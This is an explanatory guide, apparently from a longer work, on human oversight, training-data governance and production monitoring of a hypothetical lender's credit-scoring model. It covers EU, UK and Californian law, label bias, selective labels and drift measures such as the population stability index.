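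California defines human involvement more precisely. Regulations made by the state's privacy agency took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who has full authority but looks only at the score therefore does not count as involved.

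A consumer lender might seldom need this definition, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. The definition is more likely to matter to an employer that ranks job applicants. It is still a useful standard for the lender, since a manager can check what a reviewer does against each part of it.

The Dutch and Californian tests both require a reviewer to have information beyond the system's output, an understanding of that output and the power to reach a different result. Only the Dutch draft guidance expressly addresses workload and fear of punishment. This brings it closer to Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, in which a reviewer's attention and motives matter as well as her powers. None of the three tests requires evidence that reviewers improve decisions. The Dutch draft warns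 that people can bring in their own prejudices or distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

Under the GDPR, a person's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. The AI Act instead attaches duties to a system according to its intended purpose, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include selecting job applicants and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception to the latter for detecting financial fraud.

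Article 14 covers the design of a high-risk system and falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that supplies it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

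- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt safely.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It also has a duty concerning the input data it controls. Banks and other financial institutions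 can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

Under this division, deployers don't have to repair a design they cannot change, and providers don't have to staff their customers' operations. A supplier that sold the lender a scoring system with no way to override a score would have failed in its duty. If the system allowed overrides but the lender gave its reviewers no authority to make them, the lender would be at fault. But the lender's own data scientists built its model, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer. A firm that only buys software can also become a provider, for instance if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose.

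These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Private firms' older systems are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If removing the broker's code from an old model counted as a significant change, the lender could have a perverse incentive to leave it in.

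### Why adding a reviewer does not remove high-risk status

The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, state that for the listed uses, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2026). The reasoning is that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. A model that assesses creditworthiness has that purpose whether its score triggers a letter automatically or goes to a person for review.

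Without this rule, a firm could use a token human signature to remove a system's high-risk status and so avoid the Act's duty to make human oversight effective.

A provider can claim an exception for a system on the list if the system does only limited work, meaning that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The work people do may help to show that a system qualifies. Under the draft guidelines, software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews qualifies, but a tool that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. A provider that claims an exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The exceptions don't cover systems that profile people, so the lender cannot claim one.

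The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026. The Commission could still change the text before adopting it, so a firm should check for an adopted version before relying on the wording. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is meant to give providers more detail on oversight. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. Its table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings do not show what a provider would have to do in each category, or when one would be enough without the others. Following the draft also has no special legal effect. According to the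 European Commission, systems that comply with a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only once the EU's Official Journal has referenced the standard.

### The lender under two arrangements

Suppose first that the lender's reviewers confirm the score on every application, with about a minute for each. Then suppose that a reviewer reads the whole file and may depart from the score. A court would look at the details, but the likely results are:

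| Test | Reviewer confirms every score | Reviewer reads the file and may depart from the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated. The lender needs an exception and, for contract or consent, a route to human intervention | Not solely automated, if her own assessment settles the outcome |
| UK, Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement. Generally lawful with safeguards | Meaningful human involvement |
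| California's definition | No human involvement, because she does not analyse other relevant information | Human involvement, if she also knows how to interpret the score |
| AI Act | High-risk, with oversight that is probably too weak | Still high-risk. Her review can form part of the required oversight |

The right-hand column covers only the files that reviewers have time to read, and all other applicants still receive solely automated decisions. To give every applicant a full six-minute review, the lender would need 1,000 hours a week, or 29 reviewers instead of five. Otherwise it has to find a legal basis for the automated decisions and give applicants access to a person who can reverse them.

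The lender must also be able to show which arrangement it has, and counting overrides is not enough to show this. Only 3% of the model's recommendations are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 97% of the time. An outsider might conclude from that figure that the score determines the outcome, as it did for the banks in SCHUFA. Better evidence would include the documents the reviewer opened, the reasons she gave and files on which she reached a different result. The Dutch draft treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right.

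The Dutch, British and Californian tests concern a person's part in a particular decision, so they are mostly about task-level control. A reviewer could satisfy all of them while the model went on misjudging the broker's other applicants. The AI Act's duties to monitor a system, report risks and suspend it cover more of process-level control.

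## Controlling the data a model learns from and acts on

The lender's reviewers can reverse a good score for one of the broker's applicants, but the next applicant from that broker will get a good score too, because the model learned the pattern from past loans. To break the pattern, somebody has to control both the records the model learns from and the details it receives about each new applicant.

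The work has an order, because each decision limits the later ones. If the label records the wrong thing, for example, no amount of checking will make the dataset useful. At the lender, the decisions might be divided like this:

| Step | Who decides | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the label | Lending committee | What the lender wants to know, the candidate labels, and whom each would favour |
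| 2. Select the records | Data protection officer for lawfulness, lead data scientist for relevance | Why the lender collected each field, and whether it is available when someone applies |
| 3. Record their origin | Lead data scientist | The source, the date and every later change |
| 4. Check quality and coverage | A data scientist who did not assemble the records | Error rates and numbers of records for each kind of applicant |
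| 5. Approve a fixed version | Credit manager, as model owner | The results of the earlier steps and a list of known faults |
| 6. Validate live inputs | Operations manager | How often each check fails, and a sample of the failures |
| 7. Correct errors | Complaints officer for one applicant's record, credit manager for the model | Proof of the right value, and a search for similar errors |

### Choosing the label

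A lender may want to know whether an applicant can repay without hardship, but its records show only who missed payments. A borrower who pays on time by leaving her heating off all winter counts as a success in those records. Brookings, an American think tank, calls what the decision-maker cares about the "ideal target" and what the algorithm predicts the "actual target". The difference between the two causes what Brookings calls label choice bias.

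Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises organisations to state the ideal target before they work with the data. According to TechTarget's summary, they should then list each algorithm in a table with its ideal target, actual target and risk of bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a similar question for health care about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The lending committee should answer the equivalent question in writing before anyone trains a model.

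### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example of a badly chosen label comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind. Unlike most outside researchers, the team could see its inputs, its label, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

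The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

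The difference came from the label, which was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poorer access to care, lower trust in it and discrimination by doctors.

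Autor's lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025) show that a label can be right on average but wrong for each group. The label matches need on average across all patients, but on average it understates the need of Black patients and overstates that of White patients. For example, suppose two groups of equal size both need $5,000 of care per person, but one receives $4,000 and the other $6,000. Average spending equals average need, yet an algorithm that predicts spending perfectly will rank the second group as needier.

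Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and tested them on a third of the data that they had held back from training. This is what each model's highest-risk 3% looked like:

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
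| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. The new group also accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the programme exists to save money. A data scientist cannot choose between the labels by measuring accuracy, because each model is the most accurate at predicting its own label.

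The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the proportion of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The rise measures the size of the bias, not the effect of a new label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This measure may miss some remaining bias, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

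Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the same number of patients had been enrolled at each level of risk score, picking them at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. A likely explanation comes from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, which says of sepsis alerts that clinicians see one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a model performs across a population. The lender's reviewers have the same limitation because they also see one case at a time.

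### Later work on label bias

Other researchers have since asked what to do when no good label exists. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-care case and finds that giving a model more inputs can make it worse at identifying need while improving its cost predictions. For example, people who live near a hospital may use it more without being sicker. Leaving out distance to the hospital would make the cost predictions less accurate but could improve the ranking of patients by need.

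Firms may also be able to compare labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity on 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of three labels. But the labels were total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, so the researchers already knew which one should be least biased.

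The lender could run the same kind of comparison by training one model to predict three missed payments and another to predict any request for help with repayments, then looking at which applicants each would refuse. The lender's current label is also flawed if it charged some borrowers more, because their defaults then partly reflect its own interest rates. Autor notes that people on low incomes have more trouble getting loans, pay higher interest and develop worse credit as a result.

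### Selecting and checking the records

Once the committee has chosen a label, the data protection officer decides which records the lender may lawfully use, and the lead data scientist decides which are relevant. Some fields must be left out even if they predict default very well. The number of reminder calls is one example, because the lender makes those calls only after it has lent the money.

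Each record also needs a history that shows who entered it, when, from what source, and any later changes. If the lender had kept the broker's identity in that history, data scientists could have separated the broker's loans from the rest and checked whether the model worked equally well on both, without using the code as an input.

Overall error rates can hide poor data about particular groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a health-risk model that relied on family history, which the records under-reported more for some racial groups than for others. A version that ignored race underpredicted Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, the proportion of Black participants in the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. A lender generally could not lawfully add race to a credit score, so it would have to improve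 its records instead. If income is often missing from one branch's applications, the lender should find out why.

The person checking coverage looks for groups that are missing from the data or scarce in it. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of SCORE2, a European model of heart-disease risk, which its developers calibrated to average risk in four large regions. Studies in the Netherlands found that it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. The lender should count its past loans to self-employed people, first-time borrowers and other groups it expects to score, and test the model on each group.

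### Refused applicants and selective labels

A lender knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but it never learns whether those it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) list it among several sources of label bias that can interact with measurement error. The lender's credit manager wants to know what would happen if she lent to a particular applicant. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that a dataset does not directly contain the answer to a "what if" question, so analysts have to infer it using knowledge of the field.

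Suppose 1,000 self-employed people applied before the lender had a model. Staff read their bank statements and lent to the 100 with the steadiest incomes, of whom four defaulted. If 180 of the other 900 would have defaulted, the rate for the whole group is 18.4%. A model trained on those 100 loans without the bank statements learns that self-employed people default 4% of the time, so it approves too many of them. A model can also approve too few people. If staff wrongly refused nearly everyone in some group, there are few loans to show the mistake.

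The lender has several possible remedies:

- It can use the model only for applicants like those it has lent to, and send the others to reviewers. This avoids guessing, but the reviewers have no spare time.
- It can give more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. This is cheap, but it works only if the records contain everything that influenced past approvals. Here they lack the bank statements.
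- It can estimate the missing outcomes. This is also cheap, but if the estimates come from the current model, the next one will learn its mistakes.
- It can buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders. These are real outcomes, but for different loans, and there are none for people whom every lender refused.
- It can approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. This gives direct evidence about the lender's own loans, but some of them will go bad.

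Suppose the model refuses 4,000 applicants a week and the lender approves 20 of them at random, making 1,040 loans in a year. If a fifth default, at an average loss of £2,000, the sample costs £416,000 minus the interest earned on the other loans. The lender would then know the default rate among refused applicants to within about 2.4 percentage points. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample, the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to be of much use. The lender would also have to wait another year for the newest loans to have a label.

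The lender could instead sample only applicants who score between 8% and 12%. Fewer would default, and the results would help the credit manager set the threshold. But they would show nothing about the woman with the misrecorded income, because her score was 30%.

A random sample can also harm borrowers. In the first version, 208 people would default on loans that the lender would normally have refused. The lender should therefore leave out anyone who fails an affordability check, limit the size of the loans and decide in advance how many defaults would end the experiment. These protections make the evidence less complete, because the lender doesn't learn whether the people left out would have repaid, and a small loan is easier to repay than the one the applicant wanted. The experiment puts both money and customers at risk, so it should require the lending committee's approval.

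For some firms, sampling is much less risky. An insurer that pays small claims automatically can investigate a few at random, which takes staff time and causes some delay.

### Overrides as training labels

A model trained to predict reviewers' decisions will also learn their mistakes. Those decisions are still attractive as labels because the lender has them the same day, whereas it has to wait a year to see who defaults.

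Suppose the model is wrong about 50 of the 1,750 applications that reviewers read in a week. The reviewers catch 20 errors and miss 30, and they also reverse 30 recommendations that were right. The reviewed files now contain 60 wrong decisions, 10 more than the model made alone. These numbers are invented, and how accurate overrides are in practice is a separate question, but a label is not necessarily correct because a person confirmed it.

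Reviewers' deference to the model also makes their decisions less reliable as training labels. In this example, 1,700 of the 1,750 decisions repeat the model's recommendation, and the labels don't show which reviewers read the file carefully and which just clicked "approve". A new model trained on these labels mostly learns to imitate the old one. If the lender then tests the new model against reviewers' decisions, it will score well even if it is still wrong about the broker's applicants.

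Medicine has a similar problem with recorded diagnoses. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that diagnoses can depend on clinicians' judgement and limited resources instead of standard criteria, so differences between groups in the data may not reflect differences in disease.

The solution is to store what the model recommended, what a person decided and what happened later as separate facts. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and propose an auditable chain from the source data to the eventual effect. The lender's records might look like this:

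| Applicant | Model's output | Reviewer's decision | What the lender did | Outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, approve | None | Lent | Repaid on time |
| B | 11%, refuse | Approve, new job since credit report | Lent | Repaid on time |
| C | 5%, approve | Refuse, doubtful payslip | Refused | Unknown |
| D | 30%, refuse | None | Refused | Unknown |

Data scientists should train the model that predicts defaults on the last column and never change "unknown" to "repaid" or "defaulted". They can use the reviewer's column to study the reviewers. B's repayment is some evidence that the override was right, but nobody can check C's refusal in the same way.

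Some tasks, such as sorting letters by topic, have no later outcome to check decisions against, so human decisions may be the only possible labels. In that case, two people should label a sample without seeing the model's output, and a third should settle their disagreements.

### Approving a version and validating live inputs

After the checks, the data scientists save a read-only copy of the dataset with a version number, the definition of the label, the rules for leaving records out and a list of known faults. The credit manager can approve that copy, send it back or approve it only for limited use, such as for a model that scores salaried applicants. Every model carries the version number of the dataset it learned from, so someone investigating a refusal in October can find the records behind a model built in January. If a supplier built the model, the supplier may hold those records.

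Good training data does not protect an applicant whose own details are wrong. The lender recorded an income of £3,000 for the woman who earns £30,000, and a range check might not have caught the error, since some students earn that little. But if she pays £800 a month in rent, her yearly rent is more than three times her recorded income. A check that compares the two fields would have stopped the application before the model scored it.

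The operations manager has to decide how to handle a suspicious figure. Asking the applicant is better than substituting an average, which would keep applications moving but invent a fact about her. If 2% of 10,000 weekly applications fail a check and each takes three minutes to sort out, staff will spend 10 hours a week on 200 cases. Too many false alarms would encourage them to dismiss every alarm. The checks also miss gradual changes in which every individual value looks plausible, so the lender needs separate monitoring to find those.

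### Four ways to correct one wrong income

Suppose the missing zero dates from an earlier loan that the woman took out and repaid. The software copied the figure from her old file into her new application. The error is now in two places, her current record and the dataset that the model learned from. The lender can make four different corrections:

1. Correct her record. The complaints officer checks a payslip and changes £3,000 to £30,000. Data protection law in the EU and Britain gives her a right to this. It does not automatically change the refusal, so the lender must also score the application again or send it to a reviewer, and write to her with the result. It should keep a note of the old figure to explain the first decision.
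2. Correct the training set. The data scientists fix the figure in the old loan record and save a new version of the dataset. They also look for other incomes with a missing zero. One error among 200,000 loans hardly matters, but 4,000 might. These borrowers seem to have repaid loans on tiny incomes, so the model may have learned that lending to people who really earn £3,000 is safer than it is.
3. Retrain the model. Correcting the dataset does nothing to the model already in use, because training has already fixed the numbers inside it. The credit manager decides whether the errors justify six weeks of work on a new model, unless a compliance officer orders it.
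4. Remove the record's influence. The most reliable way is to train a new model without the woman's old loan and withdraw the old model. Some methods reduce the work by dividing the records among several smaller models and retraining only the one that used hers. Others adjust the existing model directly, but it is harder to prove that they have worked.

The woman needs the first correction immediately. If the search finds many similar errors, the lender should also make the second and third. The fourth would be excessive for a typing error, since retraining with the right income already replaces the wrong figure's influence. The fourth is more relevant if the lender had no right to use her record, because deleting it from the dataset would not undo what the old model learned from it.

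### Data duties under Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act will turn much of this procedure into a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems that learn from data. It covers the data that providers use to train a model, tune it and test it, and requires them to have suitable practices for managing that data. These practices must address:

- design choices, where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected it;
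- preparation, including labelling, cleaning and updating;
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- whether there is enough suitable data, and what to do about gaps;
- biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to prevent and reduce them.

The duty to state assumptions applies to the choice of label, so a provider that uses missed payments to represent inability to repay must say so. Article 10's rules on bias emphasize cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, the lender's refusals determine which outcomes it sees, and its model's recommendations influence the overrides that might become labels.

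The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The lender would therefore not be in breach over one wrong income figure, but it might be if it ignored thousands of them. The data must also suit the place and setting where the provider intends people to use the system.

Article 26, not Article 10, covers the data that a deployer feeds into a finished system. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, and that rule is more useful than Article 26 to an applicant with one wrong figure in her file.

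Checking for bias can require sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that did not use race as an input. They could detect its racial bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. A lender that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot directly compare how its model treats different ethnic groups. The AI Act allows providers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be adequate.

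## Monitoring a model in use

Checks on single applications can miss gradual changes, such as the broker's move to riskier borrowers in June. To find these changes, the lender has to measure the model's inputs and outputs and compare both with those from a period when the model worked well.

The lender also has to act before it has proof. The label records whether a borrower missed three payments in the first year, so the lender won't know the outcomes for all of this June's borrowers until next June. At 6,000 approvals a week, it would make another 312,000 loans in the meantime. Other signals arrive sooner but are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy.

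| Signal | When the lender has it | Example of a problem it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or missing inputs | Within minutes | A credit agency's data feed breaks | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Distribution of inputs | Within a week | More applicants have low incomes | Similar-looking applicants who are now riskier |
| Scores and approval rates | Within a week | Approvals fall from 60% to 45% | Changes that cancel each other out |
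| Reviewer disagreement | Within a week | Reviewers doubt one broker's applicants | Errors in files that nobody reads |
| Complaints | After some weeks | The model refuses people who could repay | Loans that the lender should have refused |
| Missed first payments | After one to two months | Fraud, or loans that were never affordable | Borrowers who get into trouble later |
| Defaults | After three months to a year | Predictions were too low | How refused applicants would have repaid |

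The quickest checks catch the most obvious faults. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar et al., 2022), based on interviews with 18 engineers who run machine learning in companies, describes a spectrum of data errors. Hard errors, such as a negative age or two swapped columns, lead to obviously bad predictions. Soft errors, such as a few missing values, still allow reasonable predictions, so they are hard to catch. Drift errors develop slowly, as live data become less like the training data. One engineer described an input that had been missing half of its values for a long time.

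The average score can stay the same even when the applicants have changed. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that drift in one characteristic may raise predicted defaults while drift in another lowers them. An analyst who watches only the average would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

If reviewers' overrides rise from 50 to 90 a week, the model may have become worse, or a new reviewer may be stricter than her predecessor. The operations manager can find out which by giving two reviewers the same files. Complaints rarely reveal mistaken approvals, because people rarely complain that a lender approved them. The broker's applicants were getting loans too easily, so the complaints officer would have heard nothing about them.

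### Results by group and business segment

Suppose the broker sends 100 applications a week, 1% of the total, and accounts for 1% of the loans. If the default rate among its borrowers rises from 3% to 15%, the lender's overall rate rises by only 0.12 percentage points. Nobody would notice this on the credit manager's monthly chart. The lender therefore needs to break down each signal by broker, product and region.

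Monitoring a lending model should include results for groups of applicants, such as age bands. A fall in young people's approval rate does not prove that the model has become unfair to them, since the young people who apply may have changed. Comparing predictions with outcomes is more informative. If the model predicted that 5% of young borrowers would default and only 2% did, it overstated their risk and probably refused others who would have repaid.

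Few firms seem to do this. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners, only a small proportion of whom monitored fairness. One respondent said it was hard to ensure fairness across subgroups without balanced outcome data for all of them. The lender would have similar difficulty with small groups, because a few more or fewer defaults can change their results considerably.

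### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI, to measure how far a distribution has moved. An analyst divides the applicants into bins, such as income bands, and compares each bin's share of applicants now with its share when the lender built the model:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50% of the lender's applicants used to earn over £30,000, 30% earned between £20,000 and £30,000, and 20% earned less. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%.

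| Income band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over £30,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under £20,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | | | 0.241 |

A bin that grows and a bin that shrinks both add to the index, so they cannot cancel each other out.

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything above 0.25 may require a new model. The lender's 0.24 is just below the top category. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the cut-offs to an example in a 1994 credit scoring book by Lewis, who did not derive them from a statistical test. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use them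 without considering how often they would cause a false alarm or miss a real change.

Both kinds of error depend on the number of applicants. If nothing has changed and the original sample was large, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. With ten bins and the broker's 100 applications a week, that is 0.09, and the index would pass 0.1 by chance in about one week in three. With all 10,000 applications, the average is only 0.0009, so the same cut-off is far too lax. If the lender's income shares moved from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, another 1,000 applicants a week would be in the lowest band, but the index would be only 0.06.

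Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, demonstrated the small-sample problem with a public dataset of 14 inputs. He drew a random batch every day for 30 simulated days without introducing any drift, and raised an alarm when the index passed 0.2. With 50 cases a day he got false alarms on all 30 days, and with 100 he got them on 29. With 200 they occurred on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 there were none. His results for other detectors are harder to trust, because tests at the usual 5% significance level should give at least 1.5 false alarms in 30 days and he reports fewer than one.

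A significance test does not solve the problem for a large lender, because it can detect shifts too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues' review, the share of men in a population of 100,000 rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change significant, although hardly any practitioner would care about it. Potgieter and colleagues propose a measure whose limit depends on the number of cases, the number of bins and the size of shift the firm will tolerate. A manager may prefer the simpler overlap measure that du Pisanie and colleagues suggest, which takes the smaller of the old and new shares in each bin and adds them up. In the lender's first example, the overlap is 30% + 30% + 20%, or 80%. The overlap also stays finite when a bin is empty in one period, whereas the PSI can become infinite.

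### Changed applicants and changed risk

A lender may see more defaults than it expected because different people are applying, or because people with the same details have become riskier. Engineers call a change in the inputs "data drift" or "feature drift", and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "concept drift". The population stability index (PSI) of the inputs measures only data drift.

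To see the difference, suppose the model predicts default rates of 1%, 3% and 6% for borrowers in the three income bands, and all three predictions were accurate when the lender built it. For simplicity, assume the borrowers have the same mix of incomes as the applicants.

| Situation | Mix of borrowers | Actual default rates by band | Average prediction | Actual average | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
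| At the start | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1%, 3%, 6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0 |
| Only the mix changes | 30%, 30%, 40% | 1%, 3%, 6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.24 |
| Only the risk changes | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2%, 6%, 12% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0 |

When only the mix changes, the index comes close to the level at which the lender might rebuild the model, even though every prediction is still right. The index is zero when rising living costs double the risk in every band, although the model now predicts only half the true risk. It still predicts a 6% chance of default for people in the lowest band, which is under its 8% threshold, so it keeps approving them when their actual chance is 12%.

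The meaning of an input can change too. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, each person gains an enquiry, and more people look risky though none of them has become less likely to repay. The PSI would rise, but an analyst would still have to find out why.

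Firms mostly monitor what they can measure immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Drift in inputs and in predictions was among the most frequently monitored properties, but concept drift was monitored in only two sources. Concept drift is difficult to detect without outcomes, which often come late.

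### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

How much the delay matters depends on the business. Two engineers told Shankar and colleagues that delay wasn't a problem for recommendation systems, because people either click on a suggestion or don't. Another said that feedback on his models took at least two weeks, and called this the "number one problem" in monitoring. But missing labels were not a major concern in the survey by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues. A lender that has to wait a year for its labels waits much longer than any of these engineers, and has three main ways to learn something sooner.

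**Early indicators.** Borrowers who took out loans in June owe their first payment in July. Suppose the broker arranged 350 of those loans, and 2% of its borrowers have usually missed the first payment. The credit manager would expect about seven missed payments. If she has counted 21 by August, chance is an unlikely explanation. She should compare loans of the same age, since older loans have had more time to go wrong. This method assumes that early missed payments still predict later defaults. They are a poor guide if a bank's payment system failed in July, and they give no warning about borrowers who will lose their jobs in December.

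The lender's own actions can also weaken the link between predicted and actual defaults. If staff phone everyone who misses a payment and agree smaller instalments, fewer borrowers will reach three missed payments. The model will then seem to have overstated the risk, although the calls prevented some defaults. The lender should record which borrowers it helped.

**Sampled file reviews.** Each week the operations manager could pick 50 of the model's automatic decisions at random and have reviewers decide them again without seeing the score. This takes five hours and displaces 50 other reviews. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewers would typically find one or two errors a week, so the results only become useful when added up over several months. A random 50 would usually include no applications from the broker, and the lender would need a separate sample for any segment it was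 worried about. File reviews also depend on reviewers being able to recognise a wrong recommendation. They may notice a doubtful payslip, but they cannot tell from the file that defaults are about to rise across the country.

**Estimates without labels.** Data scientists can also estimate the model's current performance from its scores or from older loans. If 1,000 new borrowers have an average score of 4%, they can expect 40 defaults, provided that a score of 4% still means a 4% chance of default. They can instead take older loans with known outcomes and give more weight to the kinds of borrower who are now more common. In the income example, applying the old default rates of 1%, 3% and 6% to the new mix gives an estimate of 3.6%.

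Both estimates assume that people with the same details still repay at the same rate. If the mix changed and the risk in every band also doubled, the actual rate would be 7.2%, twice the estimate. Reweighting also needs past borrowers who resemble the new ones, so it does not work for kinds of applicant the lender has never lent to. These methods can show how data drift affects accuracy, but they cannot rule out concept drift. A review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues lists the reliability of such substitutes for real outcomes as an open problem.

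### Turning a measurement into an action

To make sure somebody acts on a measurement, the lender should give every alert a limit, an owner, a deadline for responding and a default action that takes effect if the owner does nothing.

| Limit | Owner | Time to respond | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a day's applications have no income recorded | Operations manager | Two hours | Those applications wait unscored |
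| The approval rate moves by 5 points in a day | Credit manager | Same day | Automatic letters wait |
| Reviewers doubt three approvals from one broker in a week | Credit manager | End of the next working day | That broker's applications all go to reviewers |
| Missed first payments in a segment reach twice their usual rate | Credit manager | Two working days | Automatic approvals in that segment stop |
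| Income overlap with the training data falls below 90% | Lead data scientist | One week | The credit manager takes over the investigation |

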